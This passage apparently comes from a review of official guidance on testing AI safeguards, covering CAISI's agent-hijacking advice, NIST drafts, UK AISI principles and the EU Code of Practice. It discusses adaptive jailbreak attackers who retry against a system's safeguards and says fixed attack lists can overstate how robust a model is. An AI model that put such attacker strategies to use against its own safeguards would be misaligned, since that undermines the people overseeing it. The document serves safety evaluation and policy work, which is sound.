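Official guidance supports many of these choices, but most of the newest documents cover other kinds of test. CAISI's post on agent hijacking, updated in December 2025, still gives the clearest advice on adaptive attackers. One of its four lessons is that "evaluations need to be adaptive." The post advises evaluators to develop attacks for the system under test, and suggests looking at results for each type of harm and making several attempts where a real attacker could.

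In January 2026, the same centre released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, and announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing objectives, running tests and reporting results. It focuses on what models can do, but many of its practices also apply to robustness, according to a passage quoted in a comment from Princeton University.

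NIST issued two more drafts in November 2026. By then, it was using the term "super intelligence", or SI, in its titles. The new edition of the attack taxonomy, open for comment until 18 December, focuses on attacks on agents and is meant to give future standards and guides a common language. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February, covers *uplift*, or how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task. Uplift matters for judging how much harm a jailbreak could do, but measuring it is separate from finding the jailbreak.

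The UK's AISI published its principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. They set out a five-step process for testing safeguards against misuse. AISI designed the process to work for many kinds of threat and expects to update it as the field changes. In May, it followed the principles with an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable.

The guidance that the International Network completed in July 2026 explicitly excludes safeguard testing, red-team testing, and tests of agents and of a model's propensities. It therefore has no advice on how strong an attacker should be or how many attempts the attacker should get, but its advice on judges, private items and documentation is useful.

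The European Union's guidance has more legal weight. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary, but it gives developers of general-purpose AI models a way to show they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models that pose systemic risks.

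Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, as the International Network notes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a further requirement, that developers use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do. The methods must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. A list of old jailbreaks would probably not meet this standard if those people would read the replies and try again, although the requirement is mainly about capabilities rather than safeguards.

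The appendix also requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exceptions. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exception depends partly on comparing benchmark scores. If those scores came only from fixed attacks, two models could look similarly safe but differ greatly in how well they resist an adaptive attacker.
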